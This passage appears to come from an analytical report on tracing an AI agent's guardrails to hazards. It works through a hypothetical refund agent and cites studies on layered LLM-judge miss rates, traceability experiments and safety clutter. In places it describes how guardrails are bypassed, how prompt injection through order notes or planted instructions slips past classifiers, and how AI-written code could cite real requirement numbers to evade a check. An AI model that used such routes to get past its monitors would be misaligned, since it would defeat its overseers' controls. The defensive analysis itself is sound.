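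Switching off one control at a time can also make a useful control look unnecessary. If G1 and G4 both stop a certain attack, removing either one changes nothing, as with the overlapping instructions that Chakrabarti describes. Switching off two at a time can reveal the overlap, and six controls make only 15 pairs, few enough to try them all. The trace table won't help to choose which pairs to test, since G1 and G4 are in different rows and share no hazard.

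### What a complete table still hides

Suppose the team fixes everything the searches found by repairing T4, giving H5 a control and a test, and writing a test for G3. All five hazards then have a tested control, and every test fails when its control is off, but the agent may still be unsafe.

The share of covered hazards is calculated from the hazards on the list, so it changes when the list does. If an employee points out that the agent could refund an order that the customer's bank has already reimbursed, the team adds H6 and the share drops from five out of five to five out of six, although the agent is no more dangerous. In the original table, deleting H5 would have raised the share from three out of five to three out of four. A manager who sets a target for this number therefore gives people a reason to keep the list short. The share also gives a leaked address and a $51 refund equal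 weight. It is useful for tracking one agent over time against the same list, but close to meaningless for comparing two agents whose teams wrote their own lists.

A link can also be false. For example, G3 might hide only card numbers but be linked to H3 because someone called it a privacy filter. If the team tests it with a card number, the test fails when the filter is off, as it should, but the agent can still reveal another customer's address with the filter on. The switch-off test can't catch this because it shows only that the control does something, not that it addresses the hazard. The avionics rule of writing tests from requirements, never from code, is a good defence, because a tester who had read H3 and knew nothing about the filter would soon have tried an address.

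A trace table shows the same link for a weak control as for a strong one. H4 counts as having a tested control whether its classifier recognises one well-known attack phrase or stops 95% of attacks. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk from the security firm NCC Group, Brauchler says that every guardrail "can and will be bypassed". The talk is about statistical guardrails, like G4, and treats them as a supplement to hard limits on what the agent can reach.

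Writing the catch rate next to the link helps, but the rate holds only for inputs like those in the test. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested a set of 174 pattern-matching rules for agent actions. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two collections that the rules' developers had used to tune or patch them. They missed 53% in a third collection, which covered cloud systems that the rules did not target. Nobody was trying to evade the rules in any of the three collections.

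Finally, a single row can omit a second route to the same harm. G1 and G2 both apply at the refund tool. If the agent can also issue store credit, or email the finance department to request a manual refund, money can leave without passing either check, yet H1 and H2 would still count as covered. Brauchler suggests a different table, with a column for every source the model reads from and a row for everything its output can reach. Each cell records what an attacker could achieve by that path. For the refund agent, the cell where "order notes" meets "store credit" would record that anyone who can write an order note could get store credit they aren't owed. The team can then check which control, if any, lies on each path.

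### Layers that fail together

A natural response to a weak control is to add another. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that very high safety usually takes several protections because no single technique guarantees enough. How much the second control adds depends on whether it catches what the first one misses, which a trace table doesn't record.

Suppose the team puts a second classifier behind G4, and each misses 10% of planted instructions when tested alone. Out of 1,000 attacks, G4 lets 100 through. If the two fail independently, the second misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of attacks succeed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out this usual multiplication of miss rates and the condition it depends on. If the second classifier instead misses half of what G4 misses, 50 attacks get through, or 5%.

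The second classifier is no worse in this case. It still misses 100 attacks in total, 50 that the first also missed and 50 of the other 900. In general,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Separate tests measure how often each classifier misses overall, but they don't measure the last term, which can make the result anything from 0% to 10% here. The trace table looks the same in every case, with two controls linked to H4 and a passing test for each.

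Yang's measurements are close to the made-up numbers. The data included 560 agent actions that a guardrail should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have gotten past both judges, but 5.2% did. The pattern-matching rules missed 13.4% on their own, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of these judges, about what independent misses would produce.

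To compare such pairs, Yang converts the joint miss rate into an equivalent number of independent layers:

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*),

where *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two imaginary classifiers, *g* is 0.10. A joint rate of 1% gives *n* = 2, and a joint rate of 5% gives *n* = 1.3, so the second classifier is worth about a third of a layer. Any two of Yang's judges came to between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and a judge from another company brought no clear improvement. The rules plus one judge came to between 1.9 and 2.1. (These figures count a referral to a human as a miss.)

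Yang detected no link between the failures of the rules and those of the judges, but this doesn't show that they are independent, and no attacker was adapting to the defences. Yang warns that anyone familiar with the rules could word a harmful command to get past all of them, leaving only the judge to catch it. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every layer missed most cases, the rules and judges were only about halfway between failing together and failing independently. Yang also couldn't determine how much of the overlap between judges arises because some actions are hard to judge. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) lists as an open question whether the layers around agents fail independently enough to give real assurance.

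Despite these doubts, a team that relies on two layers should still run both on the same inputs and record how often both miss. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which studied defences against attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training, also found that estimates based on testing each safeguard separately understate how much the combined safeguards let through.

The test record should also state whether a person handles the cases a judge refers for review, and which model version actually responded. In Yang's study, one judge often answered "review", which passes the decision to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if that answer counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. For one of the judges, the provider answered 50 of 112 batches with a different model version from the one Yang had requested, mostly without any signal except a field in the response. A team that records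 only the version it requested may therefore record the wrong one.

### Controls that guard against the unexpected

A serious objection to searching for orphans at all is that some of the best controls don't target a particular hazard. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task needs. Brauchler's version ties every tool call to the permissions of the customer whose request the agent is handling, and keeps the mechanism where the model can't alter it. The refund agent could then open only that customer's orders, no matter what it had read or who had written it. This control protects against attacks nobody has thought of, which a list of known hazards can't do. But in a strict trace table it would have no link to a hazard, so it would be a candidate for deletion, like the old keyword list.

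The team can answer this by linking the control to a class of hazards. An entry such as "the agent uses access that the current request does not need" covers many events without listing each one. To find such classes, Brauchler suggests imagining that an attacker has replaced the model and asking what the attacker could do with its tools. The team can also write a test for the class, such as a script that uses the agent's credentials to try to open another customer's order. The attempt succeeds only if the control is off.

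If linking a control even to a class of hazards seems forced, the team can record a reason instead, as avionics engineers do for a derived requirement. "We limit permissions because our hazard list is incomplete" is a good reason. A later maintainer can also see from it that fixing one particular bug doesn't make the control unnecessary.

The problem with this reply is that a vague enough class will justify any control. "The agent harms a customer" would justify G5, G6 and every other leftover in the system. A reasonable condition is that somebody must be able to write a test for the class that fails when the control is off. The team should also leave links to classes out when it calculates the share of hazards covered. Otherwise, one link from least privilege to "any misuse of the refund tool" would make H5 appear covered, even though the agent could still refund the same order twice because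 the customer's own permissions extend to that order.

The objection does rule out using the table to rank controls by their number of links. A sandbox that limits the damage from a hundred unforeseen accidents may have one link, while a narrow filter has three.

### When to remove an orphan

Workplace researchers call protections that are no longer useful "safety clutter." *Safety clutter*, by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, defines it as waste within a safety effort that takes up attention and resources without making the work safer. The researchers held three day-long discussions with 29 construction safety professionals and spent about 200 hours on 11 building sites. People there said that rules were added after every accident and never removed. One superintendent complained, "They just add stuff without actually seeing if it works."

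Raheemy and colleagues separate clutter that a company can repair from clutter it should remove. A work permit that needs four signatures when only one signatory knows the job is repairable, because the permit may be worth having even though the extra signatures are not. Training for a task the crew no longer does is obsolete, and redesigning it won't help. They also warn against judging a whole activity at once, because companies then tend to keep everything as safety or cut too much as bureaucracy.

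Clutter and orphaned controls overlap only partly. G2 has a hazard, a link and a working test, but if managers approve 200 refunds a day without reading them, it is repairable clutter. Raising the limit so that managers receive fewer requests might protect the shop better. Least privilege may be an orphan in the trace table, but it is not clutter. Searching for orphans and searching for clutter therefore complement each other, and neither a missing link nor a nuisance is enough reason to remove a control.

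There are few records of actual removals. Australian Water Association's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* describes a trial of five administrative controls at an Australian water utility. Although the project was meant to cut clutter, it led to a recommendation to abandon only one control, a card that workers filled in to make them stop and think. The other four were to be kept: permits with a caution about overuse, inductions and pre-start meetings without their generic content, and written work methods in a simpler form. RMIT's *Decluttering occupational health and safety management systems* adds that removing clutter is risky without evidence that the removal has no unintended consequences.

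Applied to an agent, this suggests three outcomes for an orphaned control:

- *Remove it* when the thing it guarded against has gone and somebody has checked. G6 qualifies once the team confirms that the old tool is gone from every version in use and that nothing else runs inside the sandbox. The removal should be a separate change that is easy to undo.
- *Keep it* when the search turns up a reason that still holds, and write the reason down. Least privilege belongs here. So does a silent check that costs almost nothing and stands in front of something irreversible, even if its reason is only a plausible guess, as long as the record calls it a guess.
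- *Investigate it* when nobody knows the reason and the control still does something. The team leaves it on in the meantime.

Most of the building-site clutter in Raheemy and colleagues' study used up people's time, whereas a keyword list runs in a millisecond and affects nobody until it blocks a legitimate request. The case for removing old guardrails is therefore strongest for approval prompts and filters with many false alarms, and fairly weak for code that rarely interrupts anyone.

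G5 is the one to investigate. The team looks through the version history, asks whoever worked on the agent at the time, and reads the log of what the list has blocked. An empty log proves little, for the same reasons as with the reset guard. A better test is to replay stored messages and known attacks with the list on and off, and compare the results only for those that the other controls let through.

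A rule list's own catch rate is a poor guide to what it adds when other guardrails are already in place. Yang tested an old-fashioned blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 86% of dangerous actions. Each combination of three judges let between 19 and 32 dangerous actions through, counting referrals to a human as misses, and the blocklist stopped two or three of those. Yang also tried an extra pack of rules for cloud systems, which cut the main rule set's misses by a fifth but stopped nothing that the judges had let through.

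An investigation also needs an owner and a deadline. Without them, the team will end up keeping the guardrail indefinitely, which is how the clutter built up. If the replay shows that G5 adds nothing and the search has found no reason for it, the team can remove G5 and store the replay so that anyone who later suspects a mistake can rerun it with new attacks.

Construction Safety Research Alliance's *Decluttering Safety* describes plans to gather this kind of evidence through field experiments that measure what happens when companies remove safety clutter. Such experiments are slow because nobody can repeat the same day on a building site with and without a rule. An agent developer can make that comparison in an afternoon by sending the same thousand messages through two copies of the agent, one with a guardrail and one without.

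## Experiments with software developers

Researchers can test trace links by giving them to some engineers but not others and comparing the results. Nobody seems to have done this yet with an agent's guardrails, but there are several such experiments on ordinary software. In one recent study, AI models had to write the links themselves.

### Finding the code to change

The main evidence comes from *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (2015), in which Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed gave 71 people maintenance tasks on two programs that other developers had written. Participants had trace links for half of the tasks. The software vendor itemis describes the set-up in its summary, *benefits from requirements traceability when maintaining software systems*. The programs were GanttProject, which schedules projects, and iTrust, which manages medical records, with four tasks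 for each. The GanttProject tasks were real bug reports, and the iTrust tasks came from differences between old and current specifications. The links appeared in a separate window, and clicking one opened the source file and highlighted the relevant part.

The subjects sketched their solutions on paper so that scores would depend less on programming skill. The researchers graded each solution as incorrect, partly correct or fully correct, and accepted any that would have worked, even if the program's own developers had done it differently. Over 461 tasks, the average time fell 24%, from 889 seconds without links to 678 with them. The share of correct solutions rose from 50% to 74%, a gain of 24 percentage points; the headline figure of "50% more correct" is the relative increase. Dividing the average time by the share of correct solutions gives roughly 30 minutes of work per correct solution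 without links and 15 with them.

*Assessing the effect of requirements traceability for software maintenance* (Mäder and Egyed, 2012) had already reported a version with 52 subjects, who were 21% faster with links and produced 60% more correct solutions. The two reports should not count as independent confirmations, because *The benefits of traceability during software implementation* (Mäder, 2015) cites both for the same experiment. According to *Do Software Engineers Benefit from Source Code Navigation with Traceability?* (Mäder and Egyed), everyone used the same navigation tool with and without links, which strengthens the design because a better tool can't explain the difference. The subjects also needed no training to benefit.

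The 2012 paper also made a first estimate of whether links are worth creating, by comparing the time they save with the time initially spent creating them. If links take *C* seconds to create and save *s* seconds per task, that time is recovered after *C*/*s* tasks. In the larger experiment, *s* was 211 seconds. *Model-based design inspection based on traceability information models and design slicing* (Nejati, 2015) reports about 40 person-hours of modelling for a system with 30 safety-relevant requirements and 65 links. At 211 seconds per task, it would take about 680 tasks to recover 40 hours. This calculation undervalues the links because the 40 hours also covered the design diagrams and the extra correct solutions aren't counted, but it also leaves out the time needed to keep the links up to date. A one-line reason beside a guardrail takes far less time to create. If it takes two minutes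 to write and saves as much time as these links did, that time is recovered the first time anyone needs it.

Mäder and Egyed's subjects had to find the code for a change they were given, whereas an engineer reviewing an unexplained guardrail already has the code and needs to know why it is there. Links can help with both tasks, but the experiment tested only the first. Some subjects also found the links hard to interpret. One said, "Sometimes traces confused me", and several asked for comments to explain them. An engineer deciding whether to delete a guardrail needs that explanation more than help finding the right file.

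### Marks in the code

The form of a link also makes a difference. For *Effects of Explicit Feature Traceability on Program Comprehension*, Krüger, Çalıklı and colleagues recruited 49 professional developers for an online experiment in 2019. Each developer received one of three versions of about 400 lines of code from a phone program that manages photos, music and videos. The first version had no marks. In the second, comments showed where the code for each feature began and ended. In the third, each feature had its own class, a separate unit of Java code in its own file. The developers then did three tasks on how features interact and looked for three planted bugs.

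| Task | No marks: correct | Comments: correct | Separate classes: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the pairs of features that interact | 1 of 16 | 12 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Mark the lines where two features interact | 4 of 16 | 16 of 18 | 10 of 15 |
| Choose the true statements about that interaction | 1 of 16 | 3 of 18 | 8 of 15 |
| Find a bug inside one feature | 15 of 16 | 15 of 18 | 5 of 15 |
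| Find a bug where features interact | 13 of 16 | 15 of 18 | 9 of 15 |
| Find a bug in the shared code | 11 of 16 | 10 of 18 | 6 of 15 |

After correcting for the number of comparisons, Krüger and colleagues found three significant differences from unmarked code. Comments helped on the first two tasks, and separate classes made the first bug harder to find. Comments did not help participants find bugs, and neither comments nor separate classes significantly affected time. The result on time conflicts with Mäder and Egyed's, perhaps because a 400-line file needs little searching even without marks.

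In the third task, comments helped 16 of 18 developers find where two features met, but only three could then correctly say how one affected the other. Similarly, an engineer working on an agent might use comments naming a hazard to find both checks that guard against it, but not learn that one works only if the other runs first.

Nine of the 15 developers with separate classes thought the arrangement helped, although their group did worst on all three bugs. A survey asking engineers whether they like their trace table would therefore be weak evidence that the table helps.

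By analogy, a comment beside each guardrail seems likely to work better than reorganising the guardrails into one file per hazard. The analogy is loose, because a feature is something the program does, while a hazard is something that may go wrong and may have no code of its own. Comments can also become outdated without anyone noticing. *ReqToCode* (2026) points out that nothing verifies a requirement number in a comment, so if somebody renames or deletes the requirement, the comment remains and no error appears. The comments in Krüger and colleagues' experiment were correct, and one developer praised them on the condition that "they are correct".

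### AI-written code that cites its requirements

A script can catch some of these broken references. *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (Panda, 2026) tested such a script on code written by AI models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 20 programming tasks and GLM-5-turbo did 50, each under four conditions with three separate runs per condition, for a total of 840 programs. In one condition, the model had to comment every non-trivial line with the number of the requirement it served. In another, it received the same numbered specification but wrote no citations. The other two used Spec Kit and OpenSpec, existing tools that keep links outside the code or stop recording them once coding starts.

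The script lists every requirement number that is cited in the code but missing from the specification. To test this, Panda added unrequested code, such as an extra function or an unneeded software library, to one program per task. The script detected 86.4% of the additions for Claude and 88.0% for GLM, and it raised no false alarms on 210 unaltered programs. In the other three conditions it detected nothing.

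These figures are much less impressive than they look. Panda's protocol gave the added lines invented requirement numbers, such as REQ-099.1.1, so a script that looks for unknown numbers was bound to find them. The zero for the other conditions was equally certain, because those programs contained no citations. Most of the lines the script missed had no citation, and Panda recommends a second check for those. Even with both checks, unrequested code would pass if the model labelled it with the number of a real requirement.

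Neither model cited a nonexistent requirement in the 210 unaltered programs, which is a reason for further doubt. If any of those programs contained code that the model had added on its own initiative, the script did not find it. It would be more useful to measure how often models add such code, and what they cite when they do, than to measure the detection of planted numbers.

Panda's comparison of the two conditions with the same specification is sounder, since only the citations differed. Every program passed its tests in both conditions, so citations made no difference by that measure, but they did make the code less consistent between runs. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the average similarity between Claude's runs was 0.745 without citations and 0.535 with them, and GLM's fell from 0.644 to 0.510. The comparison ignored comments, so the instruction to cite must have changed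 the code itself, although Panda attributes the drop to the many possible places to put a citation. Developers who have AI models write their guardrails should rerun the guardrails' tests after adding such an instruction, in case it has changed the code.

The script is still worth copying, with hazard numbers in place of requirement numbers. It would flag a guardrail as soon as somebody deleted its hazard from the list, a broken reference that would go unnoticed in an ordinary comment. It can't check whether the guardrail does anything about the hazard it cites.

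### Reviews for security and safety

Two experiments used tasks closer to reviewing guardrails. *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* (Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 24 master's students answered questions about the security of two web applications, such as which service handles authorisation. The students had the code and a short description of both applications. For one of them, they also had a diagram of its parts and security mechanisms, with each item linked to the code that proved it was there. The average score was 6.75 out of 9 with the diagram and 4.79 without it, a 41% increase, and the students took about the same time.

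The students also had to point to code that supported each answer. Their average score for this evidence was 2.71 with the diagram and links and 3.08 without, a difference that could easily be chance, even though the links should have been most useful here. One reason for the lack of improvement is that students reported using the links for only 43 of 144 answers. Those who used them for more than half of their tasks scored 315% higher on evidence than the others, but this is not a fair test of the links because students chose whether to use them, and the more careful ones may have been more likely to do so.

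For one question, students had to say whether certain connections were encrypted, and none were. The diagram raised the score on this question from 0.83 to 1.33 out of 2, but students could almost never give evidence for their answer, since no line of code shows that encryption is absent. Schneider and colleagues consider showing missing features the hardest problem they found. A trace table has an advantage over a diagram here because it lists hazards as well as controls, and an empty cell beside a hazard is easy to see.

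In the other experiment, *Traceability and SysML design slices to support safety inspections* (2014), inspectors had to decide whether a design met its safety requirements. According to Nejati, the inspectors were master's students, and the researchers had planted faults in the design. One group had the whole design, and the other also had extracts that a program had produced by following links from each requirement. The group with extracts made more correct decisions, was less often uncertain and needed less effort. This is the best evidence so far that links from safety requirements help people find faults, but the extracts contained only the relevant parts of the design, which is more help than links alone would give.

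### What carries over to guardrails

Together, the experiments make it plausible that an engineer with links would understand an agent's guardrails better and make fewer mistakes when changing them. The effect on speed is less certain. The experiments did not test whether links prevent harm, since none of them ran anyone's changes in a live system and counted the damage. A study of 24 open-source projects did look at defects in real use. A correct answer about a guardrail prevents harm only if somebody acts on it and the guardrail would otherwise have failed.

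Except for the AI models in Panda's study, the subjects also received up-to-date links that somebody else had created. In *The Impact of Traceability on Software Maintenance and Evolution* (2021), a review of 63 papers, the most frequently reported burden is creating and maintaining links. An agent's developer has to do that work and will sometimes use wrong links. A wrong link could be worse than none if it leads an engineer to think a necessary guardrail is obsolete, but these experiments did not test that case.

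### The missing experiment

In a direct test, two groups of engineers would look for planted gaps in an agent's guardrails, one with hazard links and one without. The test has to avoid the circularity in Panda's study. If the trace table is perfect, the group that has it will find every orphaned control by looking for empty cells, and the experiment will show only that they can read a table. Some planted gaps must therefore not appear in the table, and some of its rows must be misleading.

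For an agent that handles airline bookings, the planted cases might be:

| Planted case | Example | What the trace table shows |
|---|---|---|
| Orphaned control | A check on vouchers that the airline no longer issues | An empty hazard cell |
| Untested control | A refund limit with no test | An empty test cell |
| Untested control with a useless test | A test that still passes when the injection filter is off | A complete row |
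| Missing control | Nothing stops the agent cancelling a flight the passenger has already taken | An empty control cell |
| Missing control behind a false link | A filter that hides passport numbers but not addresses, linked to "reveals another passenger's data" | A complete row |
| Necessary control with no link | A rule that the agent can open only the current passenger's bookings | An empty hazard cell |

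Three groups of engineers would review this agent. All of them would get the code, the prompts, the tests, the version history and the list of hazards. The second group would also get a one-line reason beside each guardrail, and the third would get the reasons and the trace table. Everyone would get the hazard list because otherwise a good result for the third group might come from the list rather than the links in the trace table. Schneider and colleagues gave students a diagram and links together, so they could not separate the effects of the two.

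Each engineer would report the gaps and name the guardrails to remove. The researchers would record the number of gaps found, the time taken and, separately, the number of necessary guardrails that people wanted to delete. They would then make each engineer's changes in a copy of the agent, replay the same accidents and attacks, and count the harmful actions that got through. The earlier experiments left out this last measurement. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) is a useful model for this step. In that study, every participant supervised an agent through the same simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, and its researchers fixed the automated decisions in advance so that all participants faced the same ones.

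The experiment need not be very large. If engineers' scores typically vary by 20 percentage points around their group's average, the researchers would need about 28 people in each of the three groups, or 84 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between two groups. That is only slightly more people than Mäder and Egyed had. AI coding agents could also do the same review, which would make it easy to repeat with many versions of the table, although a result for models might not hold for people.

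A second round would measure the time it takes to create and maintain links. One group of engineers would create the table, a second would change the agent's tools and update the table as they saw fit, and a third would do the review with the table as the second group left it. The hours spent on the first two stages would count against any time saved in the third. Having subjects make links under controlled conditions is practical. *Effort and Quality of Recovering Requirements-to-Code Traces* (Grünbacher, Graf and Egyed, 2010) reports an experiment in which 100 people did so for two open-source programs.

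If the engineers with one-line reasons did as well as those with the full table, developers could skip the table and the work of maintaining it. If neither group beat the engineers who had only the hazard list, developers should put their effort into the list. The table group might find more empty cells but fewer problems behind complete rows, because a tidy table gives people less reason to read the code. There is a slight hint of this in Schneider and colleagues' results, where the students who relied most on the diagram scored 20% lower than the others on evidence from the code.

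## Defects, broken links and costs in real projects

The developers in those experiments worked for a few hours with links that somebody else had made. In a real project, engineers have to make the links themselves and keep them correct for years. When they do, their software seems to have fewer defects. But even companies that must show their links to a regulator often have large gaps in them.

### Links and defects in 24 open-source projects

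Patrick Rempel and Patrick Mäder followed up the 71-subject experiment with a study of 24 medium-sized and large open-source projects. Mäder summarises the study in *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017), a collection of short papers. For each component, Rempel and Mäder measured how far the existing links supported particular development activities and compared this with the number of defects in the component.

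Measuring how well links support an activity is different from counting them. Suppose an engineer can trace 15 of a component's 20 requirements to code but only five to a test. The links are 75% complete for finding the code that a changed requirement affects, and 25% complete for choosing which tests to rerun. A team could score an agent's guardrails in the same way.

Mäder reports that links significantly affected a component's defect rate, but does not give the size of the effect. A significant effect is one that chance is unlikely to explain, but it may still be small. The study also only observed projects, so the links may not have caused the difference. For example, a careful developer might link 90% of changes and introduce a defect in 2% of changes, while a hurried one links 30% of changes and introduces a defect in 8% of changes. If each makes the same number of changes to a separate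 component, the well-linked component will have a quarter as many defects, even if nobody opens a link. An easy component could also have fewer defects and more links, because its developers spend less time fixing bugs and have more time to record links.

Bias in the other direction is also possible. *Traceability in the Wild* (2018) explains that links between code changes and bug tracker entries are the basis for connecting bug reports to source code. If researchers use these links to assign bugs to components, a component whose developers rarely record them will appear to have fewer bugs than it does, which would hide some of the benefit of good links.

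The 71-subject experiment avoids the problem of careful developers because each person worked both with and without links. Together, the two studies make it likely that links prevent some defects, but they don't show how many. Researchers could get a better estimate by comparing defects before and after the date when projects began to require links with defects in similar projects that made no such change.

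### Checking projects against safety guidelines

*Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) turns three safety guidelines into lists that a program can check. The guidelines are DO-178B (the predecessor of DO-178C) and its counterparts for cars and spacecraft. Each list contains the kinds of item a project must have, such as requirements and test cases, and the kinds of link that must connect them. The program loads a project's records as a network and goes through it item by item to find what the guideline requires but the project lacks.

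The method's first published results, in 2014, covered seven safety-critical systems, and none of them fully conformed to its guidelines. The thesis gives detailed counts for four projects. Two are modelling tools from an initiative called TOPCASED, and one of these, TOPCASED-REQ, is itself a tool for tracing requirements. GeneAuto converts engineering diagrams into program code, and RAMI controls network traffic in Linux. Against DO-178B, the results were:

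| Project | Requirements | Recorded links | Required kinds of link that were absent | Individual links missing as a result | Further gaps in the kinds that were present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPCASED-SAM | 123 | 250 | 7 | 3,480 | 8 |
| TOPCASED-REQ | 58 | 56 | 7 | 2,115 | 0 |
| GeneAuto | 69 | 209 | 7 | 1,383 | 167 |
| RAMI | 48 | 553 | 7 | 1,377 | 74 |

The thousands of missing links are less alarming than they look, because a single omission can produce hundreds of them. When a project has no links of a required kind, the program counts one missing link for every item that should have had one. The total also depends on the guideline: with the same records, TOPCASED-SAM was missing 3,480 links under the aviation guideline, 2,316 under the one for spacecraft and 1,268 under the one for cars. Agents have no agreed guideline of this sort, so a team's count of missing links would depend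 mostly on which links it chose to require.

GeneAuto's 167 further gaps are more worrying than the other 1,383. An engineer who finds no test links knows not to rely on them, but one who finds links for most items may assume that an item without a link has no test, or may not notice the gap. Some of RAMI's gaps may exist only in the data, because Rempel had no access to RAMI's test cases.

The program found no wrong links in any of the four projects. But it compares the kinds of link in a project with the kinds in the guideline, so it would accept a link from a requirement to the wrong test. It would also accept the false link in the refund agent's table, from a filter for card numbers to the hazard of leaking a customer's data. Rempel didn't count redundant links because an extra link doesn't breach a guideline.

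For an agent's guardrails, the gaps would have these consequences:

| Gap in the record | Consequence for an agent |
|---|---|
| A control has no link to a test | The control may be untested, or a test may exist that nobody linked |
| A control has no link to a requirement or hazard | The control is orphaned |
| A hazard has no link to a control | The hazard is uncovered, at least on paper |
| The project has no list of hazards | Every control without some other recorded reason is orphaned |
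| Two links record the same connection | The control still seems to have a reason after the team deletes one of them |
| A link has no explanation | Nobody can tell what change would make it stale |

Commercial projects had similar gaps even when Rempel judged them by their own aims. In interviews of three to six hours, engineers and managers from 17 projects explained what they wanted to use links for, and Rempel worked out which kinds of link those uses needed. Every project lacked at least one needed kind, with a median of three and a maximum of eight. Only two projects kept kinds of link that served none of their stated purposes. The results rely on interviewees' accounts because the companies did not give Rempel access to their records, but they suggest that missing links are a much more common problem than unnecessary ones.

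Rempel also showed the results of such checks to 17 people who had worked on or certified safety-critical projects, and asked whether each type of problem indicated a safety risk. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), missing kinds of link averaged 1.41 and wrong kinds averaged 0.12. For someone deciding whether to delete a guardrail, wrong links may well be the more serious problem, because they can lead that person to stop looking for the guardrail's reason too early.

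### What manufacturers send to the FDA

Manufacturers seeking approval for a medical device have a strong motive to present good traceability links. In *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, Mader, Jones and colleagues (2013) evaluated the traceability information in ten submissions that manufacturers had prepared for the FDA. They found nine widespread problems that made it harder for reviewers to judge a product's safety in good time. According to Rempel, all the manufacturers had tried to follow the FDA's guidance, but almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies, including missing paths, missing links, redundant links and links at the wrong level of detail.

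A correct link can still be useless if it isn't specific enough. Suppose the maker of the infusion pump links "refuse any rate above the drug's maximum" to a 200-page test report. The right test may be in there, but the reviewer has to find it. An agent developer would make the same mistake by linking every guardrail to the whole test suite. In the submissions, such problems made it very hard to understand why individual links were there.

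Ten submissions are too few to estimate how common these faults are among all manufacturers, and a device with poor records may still be safe. But the submissions do show that requiring links by law doesn't guarantee that they are useful. Rempel says links are often an afterthought in current practice, and a team that fills in a table just before a deadline will tend to produce what the reviewer asked for rather than what an engineer could use. An agent developer's customers or auditors would learn more by picking ten guardrails at random and asking to see the reason and test for each than by receiving a complete table.

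### The cost of making and maintaining links

Of the 63 papers covered in *The Impact of Traceability on Software Maintenance and Evolution*, 22 mention the effort of making and maintaining links. Only three discuss the work of understanding links, two the work of applying them, and two the time it takes to learn how. Nejati's figure of 40 person-hours for 65 links is about 37 minutes per link, including the design diagrams.

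At that rate, 100 links for an agent's guardrails would take 62 hours. One-line reasons, at two minutes each, would take just over three hours. Upkeep could take more time than either. If the team changes prompts and tools every week, these changes affect one link in five, and rechecking a link takes five minutes, upkeep would take 100 minutes a week, or about 87 hours a year. A team with a stable agent would spend much less time.

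Aviation partly avoids this cost by changing its software less. The European initiative Open-DO describes a "big freeze", in which assessment and certification cost so much that companies find it difficult to change a certified product. Rempel proposes rerunning the automatic check whenever someone changes the project. The check needs no manual work, but connecting it to the project's record-keeping tools may take custom programming.

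Links also go out of date because different people maintain each end. *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2023) attributes the difficulty of maintaining safety cases to the disconnect between safety analysis and development. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In an agent project, a security team might keep the threat model in a document while developers change the agent's tools in a code repository, so neither team sees when the other breaks a link.

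### A company without the links

*When Traceability Goes Awry* (Fucci, Alégroth and Axelsson, 2022) describes a case in which researchers needed traceability links that a company didn't have. The company, a large unnamed telecommunications firm, sells systems such as online charging and mobile payments to operators worldwide. Its test department suspected that the effort put into testing was not reflected in the quality seen in use, a problem the researchers called quality inflation.

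Managers thought testers were deliberately writing "happy" test cases, ones likely to pass, and leaving thorough testing for later. To investigate, the researchers wanted to compare the tests for requirements that gave little trouble with the tests for those that gave a lot. They had access to the requirements, source code, test results and defect reports, and everyone had assumed these were linked.

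The links from requirements to tests were mostly missing. Requirements were in one system, defect reports in another, manual tests in a third and automated tests in a code repository. A typical requirement was a 20-to-40-page document, so matching it to tests by hand was slow, and in most cases the researchers found it impossible. They stopped the project before they could try a solution.

A company that wanted to know whether its agent's guardrail tests were too easy would run into the same problem. It might have hundreds of passing tests and no way to tell which hazards they covered. The team could prevent most of this by numbering each hazard from the start and putting that number in the name of every test that covers it.

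The case also counts against the strongest claims for traceability. The company developed and sold complex products without these links, and Fucci and colleagues know of no empirical evidence from industry for the common claim that a software project needs traceability to succeed. However, the company couldn't find out why its testing wasn't working, which is a serious handicap for software that handles payments.

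### What engineers use instead

Researchers most often recommend links for change impact analysis, or working out what else a proposed change will affect. Of the 63 papers in the 2021 review, 38 say that links help with this. The evidence is thin, however. Of the 63 papers, 36 rely on toy examples or demonstrations, and only 12 draw on industrial studies or practice. Sixty have no author from industry.

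Engineers seem less convinced. Fucci and colleagues cite a case study in which developers handling changes preferred flexible forms of information to formal ones such as trace links. Participants in a survey covered in the 2021 review complained that links cost too much for small and medium-sized projects.

This preference is often sensible. If a developer renames the refund agent's payment tool, searching the code for the old name will quickly find the checks that use it, and the tests will probably catch anything the search missed. But suppose the developer adds a second tool that issues store credit. The $50 approval rule should cover it too, but no existing code mentions store credit, so a search finds nothing and the old tests still pass. A link from the rule to the hazard "the agent gives away too much money" would help, because someone reading the hazard could see that it applies to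 the new tool. Trace links are therefore most valuable when a change adds a new way to cause a known harm.

### Who does the work and who benefits

An engineer who adds a guardrail after an accident knows why it is there, so writing the reason down is a small chore that brings them almost no benefit. The person who benefits may be an auditor, or a stranger who wants to remove the guardrail two years later. The engineer may therefore never link the guardrail to its reason, even when the link would save others far more time than it takes to write.

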